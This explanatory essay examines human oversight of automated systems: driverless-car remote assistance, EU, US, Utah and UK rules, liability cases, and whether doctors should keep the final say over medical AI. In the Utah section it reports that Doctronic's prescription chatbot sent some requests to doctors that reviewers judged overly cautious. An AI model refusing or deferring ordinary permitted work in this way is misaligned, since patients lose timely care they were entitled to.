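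An update for power cuts may not help in other emergencies. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). It is unclear whether a shortage of remote help contributed.

### Criticism and new rules

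Markey's office also criticizes Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines. These agents need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one, though Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. Those rules matter when an agent answers a question about a school bus. But the Austin error came from an agent in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not prevent such mistakes. Error rates for each site and type of question would be more informative than the agents' locations. Waymo audits samples of its agents' work but has not published an error rate.

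The office found no federal standards for remote assistance. A voluntary industry guide has existed since 2023, and the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed in 2025 that Waymo followed it. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that sets training and reporting requirements. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said he was preparing a bill.

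California has gone further with a 2024 law, AB 1777. Since July 1, 2026, it has required companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but not the time cars spend waiting for answers from remote assistants. The law also lets first responders order driverless cars to keep out of an emergency area. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that they can cope with large crowds and changing traffic.

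NHTSA is planning national rules too. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies in July to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. Regulators would need to test the whole service, including its remote staff, with hundreds of simulated cars requesting help at once. A test of one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco.

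## Who is responsible when a person oversees the machine?

If a remote assistant wrongly tells a driverless car that it may pass a school bus and the car injures a child, the assistant, the operating company and the software's developer could each be to blame. The same question of blame arises when a doctor follows a diagnostic program's bad advice. The EU requires developers to make oversight possible, American law uses a clinician's review to decide which software needs approval, and Britain has passed a law that protects the person in the driver's seat.

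### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment under medical device law. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

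- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses the system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

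Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The oversight measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the way people use it, so a hospital could in principle meet the duty by monitoring a program's results over time. Article 14 requires two people to confirm an output only for systems that identify someone remotely, for example by their face, with exceptions for policing and border control.

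*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that a developer cannot use the overseer as an excuse for a poor system, because the act separately requires accuracy, robustness and risk management. The duty concerning automation bias looks weaker, since it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the problem. In the Pakistani trial, the doctors followed flawed advice even after 20 hours of training.

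### A later start, with exceptions

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

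Older systems get a further exemption. A developer that has put even one unit of a diagnostic program on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage developers from making major improvements to old software.

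In May 2026 negotiators rejected a proposal to exempt medical devices from most of the act, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Commission may limit particular duties, including those in Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

Cars are largely outside the act. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists motor vehicle approval laws among those to which only a few of the act's provisions apply. Article 14 therefore does not directly bind carmakers, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when writing certain vehicle rules.

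Organizations already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Clinician review in American law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that a clinician must approve an AI's output. It authorizes each medical device for a stated use, which may or may not include a clinician. It could therefore authorize IDx-DR to check photographs of the retina without a clinician.

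Clinician review matters more in deciding whether the FDA regulates a program. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. It must not analyze medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Mammogram software needs authorization because it analyzes images, but a program that suggests a treatment from a patient's written record may not.

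The exemption assumes that doctors who can review the program's reasoning will do so. But a busy doctor may accept the recommendation without checking it, and then neither the regulator nor the doctor has examined it.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing prescription renewals that no longer require a clinician's approval. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own laws for companies in a trial program, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

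The chatbot cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it refers doubtful cases to a doctor. In the first of the pilot's three phases, a doctor must authorize every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), this phase covers the first 250 patients, but Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of drug.

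Accounts of the second phase differ more. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says in its summary of the contract that doctors will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. Doctronic told Fortune that it would check a random 10%. The difference matters for rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones. A 10% sample would typically contain one of them, with a 35% chance of containing none. Even a full review would come too late for a patient who had already taken the drug.

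Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | What the doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | The first doctor agreed with 66. After a second review, at least one doctor had approved 70. |
| Refer to a doctor | 28 | They agreed with 19 referrals and considered 9 overly cautious. |

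If a doctor's approval had not been required, about two renewals that neither doctor had endorsed would have gone through. They might not have harmed anyone, and a doctor who asks for more information may simply be careful. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and some of their agreement with the AI may reflect automation bias. Utah has started an independent review.

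The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents after about three months. It also offered no robust evidence of benefits, most of which were to be measured later. Since doctors were still approving every renewal, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the chatbot would be alone. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

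Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the program, which they had learned about from the news. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program. The state has since set up a joint working group with the licensing board and gone ahead with other trials. By October it had four AI pilots, and two large health systems had signed on, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

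### Britain's "user-in-charge"

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with cars that can drive themselves for part of a trip. The government can authorize one only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The car must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and has immunity from prosecution for how it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities can fine the company that took responsibility for it when it was authorized, or withdraw the authorization. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and the condition of the car.

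The car may ask the person to take over, but it must give enough warning and be able to cope safely if they do not respond. The immunity ends when the warning period ends. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator takes on duties like dealing with breakdowns.

Under an earlier act, passed in 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, so an injured person does not have to show which company made the mistake. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

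The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the 2024 act fully in force in the second half of 2027. The immunity will not cover people who drive partly automated cars, because they must still watch the road and are legally the drivers.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

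One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Pilot error is only part of the explanation, because the automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them when flying was hardest.

Htin applies the idea to the Tempe crash in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. After the crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. She was partly to blame, so the idea is more useful as a warning against ending an investigation with the operator and overlooking her employer's failures.

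### The Tesla verdict

A jury considered how to divide the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A man was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a partial automation system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

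Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and had done too little to keep them attentive.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

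The driver does not fully fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because he could have prevented the crash by looking up. The jury gave him most of the blame, but it also held Tesla responsible for designing and selling a system that made his inattention more likely. A court can therefore hold the manufacturer responsible as well as the person nearest the machine. This does not always happen, and Tesla had won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023. The Florida plaintiffs also needed years of litigation and technical evidence to make their case against the company, while the driver's mistake was obvious from the start.

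### The doctor as safety net

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that medicine is creating a similar problem. In their example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

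Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 100 lumps, three of which are cancer. A doctor who overrides the AI every time spares 97 patients a needless biopsy but may face three lawsuits. A doctor who always accepts its recommendation is much less likely to be sued, since a biopsy that finds nothing looks like caution. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives doctors a strong personal reason not to correct the AI's false alarms, even though they are supposed to.

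Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that putting a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors, who already have too little time and often cannot see how the program reached its answer. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This would be an overstatement if it were describing binding law, given IDx-DR and the wording of Article 14. But the American exemption for advisory software supports their main point, because the doctor's presence can be the reason the developer avoids regulation.

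Defenders of clinician review can reply that patients need someone answerable for a medical decision. A doctor can explain the decision, and a licensing board can question the doctor and stop them from practicing. Responsibility is less certain without a doctor. In Utah, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, but Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company would be responsible for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would.

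This is a good argument for making somebody responsible, but it doesn't have to be the person who checks the output. A doctor could be responsible for choosing a suitable tool and following up with the patient, and the developer for the tool's accuracy. British law divides responsibility in roughly this way for self-driving cars.

Htin reaches a similar conclusion from the Hand formula, which American courts sometimes use to decide whether someone was negligent. A person or company is negligent if they failed to take a precaution and

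B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a developer could add a warning for unfamiliar images for $1 million, and without it there were a 50% chance of harm worth $4 million, then P × L would be $2 million and leaving it out would be negligent. For a doctor, however, the cost of checking may have no sensible value. If a program detects patterns that no human can see, the doctor cannot verify them however hard they try.

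Htin would therefore presume that the developer was negligent after an unexplained injury, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognized safety standard. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, takes a similar but more limited approach. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

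### Changing who is responsible

How responsibility is assigned might also affect how well doctors diagnose. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in a randomized trial with Chinese doctors. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if it differed from the AI's.

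The researchers told one group that doctors were fully responsible for the outcome and another that doctors shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group had "dynamic" responsibility, with reminders of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI. A control group got none of these arrangements. Each group had 24 doctors in the final analysis.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
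|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Making doctors fully responsible had no detectable effect on accuracy. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, though chance could explain the difference. Equal sharing clearly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy.

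The groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the doctors saw the AI's advice. Doctors with shared responsibility and those who got reminders both changed their answers more often than the control group. The reminders may have helped doctors recognize when a change was justified, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so the reason is uncertain.

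Nobody could sue these doctors and no patient could come to harm, so the full-responsibility result is weak evidence about real liability, which might make doctors more careful or just more defensive. Doctors might also ignore the reminders after seeing them for months. Still, the trial suggests that the timing and wording of a reminder can matter more than a general statement that the doctor is in charge.

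### What a law would have to demand

For oversight to be real, a law would first have to give overseers authority they can use without being punished. Formal permission to override is not enough. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a Polish system for sorting job seekers. Employment advisers could overrule its decisions, but some managers discouraged or even prohibited this. A law could require hospitals to record overrides and protect staff who make them in good faith, even when the machine turns out to have been right.

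The overseer also needs time. If checking an output properly takes three minutes, one person can check 20 an hour. A hospital that sends that person 60 an hour has decided that most will not be properly checked. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which might include time, but sets no limit on workload. A regulator could require each organization to measure how long a proper check takes and employ enough people to do it. A driver likewise needs enough warning to understand the situation before taking control. If the car cannot provide that warning, the law should not count the driver as a safeguard against sudden failures.

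In each case, an overseer needs to know whether the system is uncertain or working outside its operating conditions, and which facts it was not given. A general explanation of how the system works does little to help a doctor find a mistake in one scan. A doctor who knows that the system was not given the patient's earlier images has a specific reason to look at them.

Training should cover the system's failures. Htin proposes holding a hospital liable if it gives staff no practice with a diagnostic program that is wrong or biased. Such training would have to continue after people start the job, because software updates can introduce new kinds of error.

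Finally, somebody has to test whether the overseer catches errors, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires. Airport security already does this with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. A law could require similar tests wherever a company relies on human review as a safeguard, using simulators to test drivers.

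The tests would also have to count how often reviewers wrongly override correct outputs. The rate at which people agree with the machine is a poor substitute for counting these errors. In Spain, police officers followed an algorithm's assessments of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That could mean the algorithm was usually right or that the officers rarely questioned it.

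When overseers fail such a test, disciplining them would often be the wrong response. The EDPS warns against making them scapegoats and recommends looking for causes such as too many alerts or unclear procedures. If better conditions do not raise the detection rate, the organization should have to add another safeguard or restrict what the system may do.

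## Should people keep the final say?

An organization that tests its overseers may find that its machine does better without them. Some researchers expect this to become common in medicine. The main American doctors' associations insist that doctors must stay in charge.

### AI without a doctor

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, argue that AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. Their claim covers five "cognitive" tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It rests on these premises:

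- AI already matches or beats doctors at all five tasks.
- Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
- The gap will widen, because AI keeps improving while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, and perhaps for a lot of it.

Much of their evidence that AI beats doctors comes from the tests of o3, AMIE and Microsoft's orchestrator. In text consultations with actors, AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for the doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Medical Economics describes a randomized trial with real patients who had type 2 diabetes and needed to find the right dose of insulin. Those guided by a voice-based AI found it in a median of 15 days, while those under ordinary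 care took more than 56. The AI's advantage may have been availability more than judgment, since a program can adjust a dose between appointments.

Emanuel and colleagues claim that when an AI is better than a doctor, adding the doctor makes the results worse. They rely on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. They also point to chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs. Chess is a favorable example for their claim because the program has complete information about the board and every game has a clear result.

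Their explanation is partly "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among experts. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gave a simpler reason, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to add an error than remove one. By the break-even rule, that is true unless the doctor almost never overrides a correct answer.

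### Weak points in the argument

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, and that models can behave unpredictably when researchers try to make them fail. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but the 2024 meta-analysis they rely on also covers mostly older systems. This weakens their claim about human-AI teams less than it otherwise would, because Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their later review of generative AI.

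Two of the four authors could profit if autonomous care succeeds. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This is a good reason to check which studies they chose, although doctors' associations also have a financial stake in the answer.

A more serious problem is that most of the studies measure how well AI performs a task, not whether patients get healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model helped clinicians document their diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed as often as it did without the model. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it cannot show how AI would perform alone, but it does show that doing better on a task doesn't always make patients healthier.

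### Oversight as an excuse

A different objection applies even where the machine performs poorly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking these policies require. The policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them. They also create a false sense of security and let agencies shift blame to the staff who operate the system.

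Suppose a program would wrongly stop payments to 5% of people on welfare. Officials would probably reject it if it worked alone. They might accept it if a clerk had to approve each decision. But if the clerk had two minutes per case and caught one error in ten, 4.5% of people would still wrongly lose their payments. The clerk's role would probably reassure the public too, since even a symbolic human role can make AI feel more familiar, according to In-Mind.

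One reply is that agencies could give the clerk more time and real authority. That clerk could also explain decisions and listen to appeals, which has value even if accuracy stays the same. Green also does not recommend simply removing the clerk. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and then have the public review the plan. People would then have their most important say before the system starts, when they can still refuse it.

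### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

In driving, keeping people in charge for too long could cost lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many with a computer model, which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains through two examples:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
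| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early case, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, mostly because people keep driving themselves for another 20 years. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and in every one early introduction saved more lives in the long term. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless car company, and says that this did not influence the report.

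The number of lives lost by waiting depends on how self-driving cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars learn largely by driving on public roads, so delaying their sale also delays their improvement. They thought it implausible that cars could improve quickly without wide use. But Waymo achieved its large reduction in injury crashes with only a few thousand cars in a handful of cities. Waiting may therefore cause fewer extra deaths than in Kalra and Groves's example, although it still causes some if cars that are already safer stay off the road.

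"10% safer" also means safer than the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. A careful driver with half the average risk would be 80% more likely to crash in such a car (0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8). The policy could save many lives overall while putting some people in more danger. Kalra thought the best time was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect", not the earliest possible date. She warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry.

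### When the machine overrules the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged plane into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system, which Lockheed Martin helped develop, that takes over when the plane is about to crash. Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* explains that the system compares the plane's predicted path with a stored terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g without waiting for the pilot's permission.

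A student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The automatic ground collision avoidance system began to pull the plane out of its dive, and the student woke up in time to help. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory says that crashes into the ground cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them, which would be nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two types of jet.

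A pilot who is awake almost never wants to hit the ground, so the system rarely acts against the pilot's wishes. Engineers could also state exactly when the system should act, which is much harder for software that has to recognize a tumor. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's combat planes, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The pilot can override it and so keeps the final say in principle, but the system can act without waiting for a pilot who may be unconscious.

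Automation can also contribute to the same kind of crash. In November 2026 an American safety committee for private flying warned that pilots who rely too much on autopilot and lose their skill at flying by hand risk hitting the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). An autopilot takes over the routine flying that keeps pilots in practice, whereas the F-16 system leaves that flying to the pilot and acts only in the last seconds. Automatic emergency braking in cars works much like the F-16 system.

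### What the doctors' associations want

The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, says that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". Both associations say that keeping AI in a supporting role will "ensure maximum benefit and minimum harm to patients", according to Advisory Board (2026).

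The AMA's new framework, published the same week as the JAMA article, lists doctors' lasting responsibilities as human connection, clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

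Most doctors agree with the associations. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which 99% of doctors said that doctors should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI, and none wanted AI to manage even routine decisions without them. The survey shows what doctors want, but not whether their control reduces harm. The strongest reasons to think it does concern failures that an average does not reveal.

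### Rare failures that every copy shares

Suppose a program is right about 98% of patients, and a new disease appears that affects one patient in 2,000. The program was not trained on it and misses every case. Its accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice, but among two million patients it misses 1,000 people with the disease.

Doctors would also miss many of the early cases, but they would not all miss the same ones, and a doctor who recognized the disease could warn the others. If every hospital used the same program, every copy would make the same mistakes, including any copy used to check another. Somebody outside the system has to notice the mistakes, as hospital staff in London did when Google's screening program recalled too many women.

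That outsider does not have to approve every decision. If doctors independently examined a random 1% of the two million patients, they would see about ten people with the new disease, which might be enough to make a doctor suspicious. A program built differently could also be the outsider, although Shi and colleagues found that people complemented a model better than a second model did.

The program could also pass unfamiliar cases to a doctor, if it can recognize them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of online urgent care that included only simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. Even so, the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, which a clinic would still need doctors to handle.

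### Choices that depend on the patient

Some medical decisions have no correct answer that a test could reveal. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer might choose surgery, which can leave him incontinent, or regular monitoring, which leaves the cancer in place. Two men with identical test results can reasonably choose differently. The AMA's framework therefore makes doctors responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals".

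This is a strong argument against letting a program choose the treatment, but it supports giving the final say to the patient, not the doctor. A doctor may be better than a program at helping a frightened patient work out what matters to them. That is a claim about skill, which researchers could test by asking patients months later whether they regret their choice.

Patients also want comfort from a person. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that this person need not be a specialist, since a nurse chosen for kindness could visit the patient at home while AI handles the technical decisions. The doctor and author Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", while patients who can get a doctor will have one who uses AI. If Emanuel and colleagues are right about accuracy, patients treated by AI alone would get better diagnoses.

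### Who will teach the next system?

Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. Experts also label the examples that programs learn from and decide whether a new version is good enough, so a profession that gradually lost its skills could no longer do either job well.

Experts need practice, but their mistakes while practicing can harm patients. Suppose a program errs on 2% of scans and a trainee radiologist on 6%. If the hospital acts on the trainee's answers, it makes 40 more errors per 1,000 scans than if it acts on the program's. It can avoid these extra errors by having the trainee commit to an answer and then acting on the program's. The trainee still practices, and disagreements show a senior doctor which scans are worth checking.

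The need for skilled people is therefore a reason to keep training them, but not necessarily to let them overrule the machine. However, nobody has shown that doctors stay as skilled when their answers do not count, and a hospital that wants to save money may soon question paying for readings it does not use.

### A reviewer who lowers accuracy but reduces harm

Emanuel and colleagues argue mainly about performance, while the doctors' associations talk about harm. An invented example shows how better performance may not mean less harm. A program decides which of 10,000 patients with headaches need an urgent brain scan. It can miss an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, or order a needless scan. A doctor then reviews every decision.

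The doctor catches 10 of the program's 40 missed emergencies but wrongly cancels one urgent scan. The doctor also cancels 20 needless scans and, out of caution, orders 150 new ones. Suppose a missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless scans, so that

total harm = 50 × missed emergencies + needless scans

| | Program alone | With the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 40 | 31 |
| Needless scans | 160 | 290 |
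| All errors | 200 | 321 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Total harm | 2,160 | 1,840 |

The doctor makes the decisions less accurate but reduces the harm by 15%. A study that measured only accuracy would recommend removing the doctor.

Now suppose the program improves and misses fewer emergencies. The doctor still catches a quarter of them, and nothing else changes.

| Emergencies the program misses | Harm, program alone | Harm, with the doctor |
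|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,160 | 1,840 |
| 16 | 960 | 940 |
| 12 | 760 | 790 |

The doctor's review goes from helpful to harmful somewhere between 16 and 12 missed emergencies. The doctor is as careful as before, but too few dangerous mistakes remain to make up for the needless scans. This supports Emanuel's prediction that review becomes harmful as AI improves, though the change comes later than a comparison of accuracy would suggest.

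### Disagreements about facts and about values

A hospital could measure most of the numbers in the example. If the doctor wrongly canceled 11 urgent scans instead of one, the review would increase both kinds of error, and nobody could defend it by saying missed emergencies matter more.

The hospital would also need to compare adding the doctor with alternatives, such as setting the program to order scans more readily. If that prevented more than nine missed emergencies for 130 extra needless scans, it would be better than adding the doctor. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews would also take 500 hours that the doctor could spend on other patients.

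The figure of 50 is partly factual, because it depends on how often a missed emergency kills and how often a needless scan leads to needless treatment. But it also depends on how much worry, expense and minor injury people will accept to prevent a death, which no trial can settle. People who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether to keep the doctor. With the program that misses 12 emergencies, someone who uses the figure of 50 would not keep the doctor, but someone who thinks a missed emergency is as bad as 100 needless scans would, because they would calculate a harm of 1,290 with the doctor and 1,360 without.

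The formula leaves out other values. Emanuel thinks people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. Someone who considers deaths caused by machines inherently worse might accept a few more deaths in total to avoid them. Some people also want a person to be accountable for the decision, whatever the error rate.

The factual part of the dispute is easier to resolve. Emanuel and Ranji disagree about what the current evidence shows, but both want studies of AI in real care. The most useful trial would randomly assign patients to AI alone or to AI with a doctor, then count deaths and serious injuries as well as correct diagnoses. Emanuel says uncertainty about regulation, liability and payment is holding such studies back.

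Where the remaining disagreement is about values, a clinic could let patients choose whether a doctor reviews the program's decision, since they bear most of the risk. But a driverless taxi also endangers people who didn't choose to ride in it, such as cyclists, so the public has to decide through its laws how safe the taxi must be.
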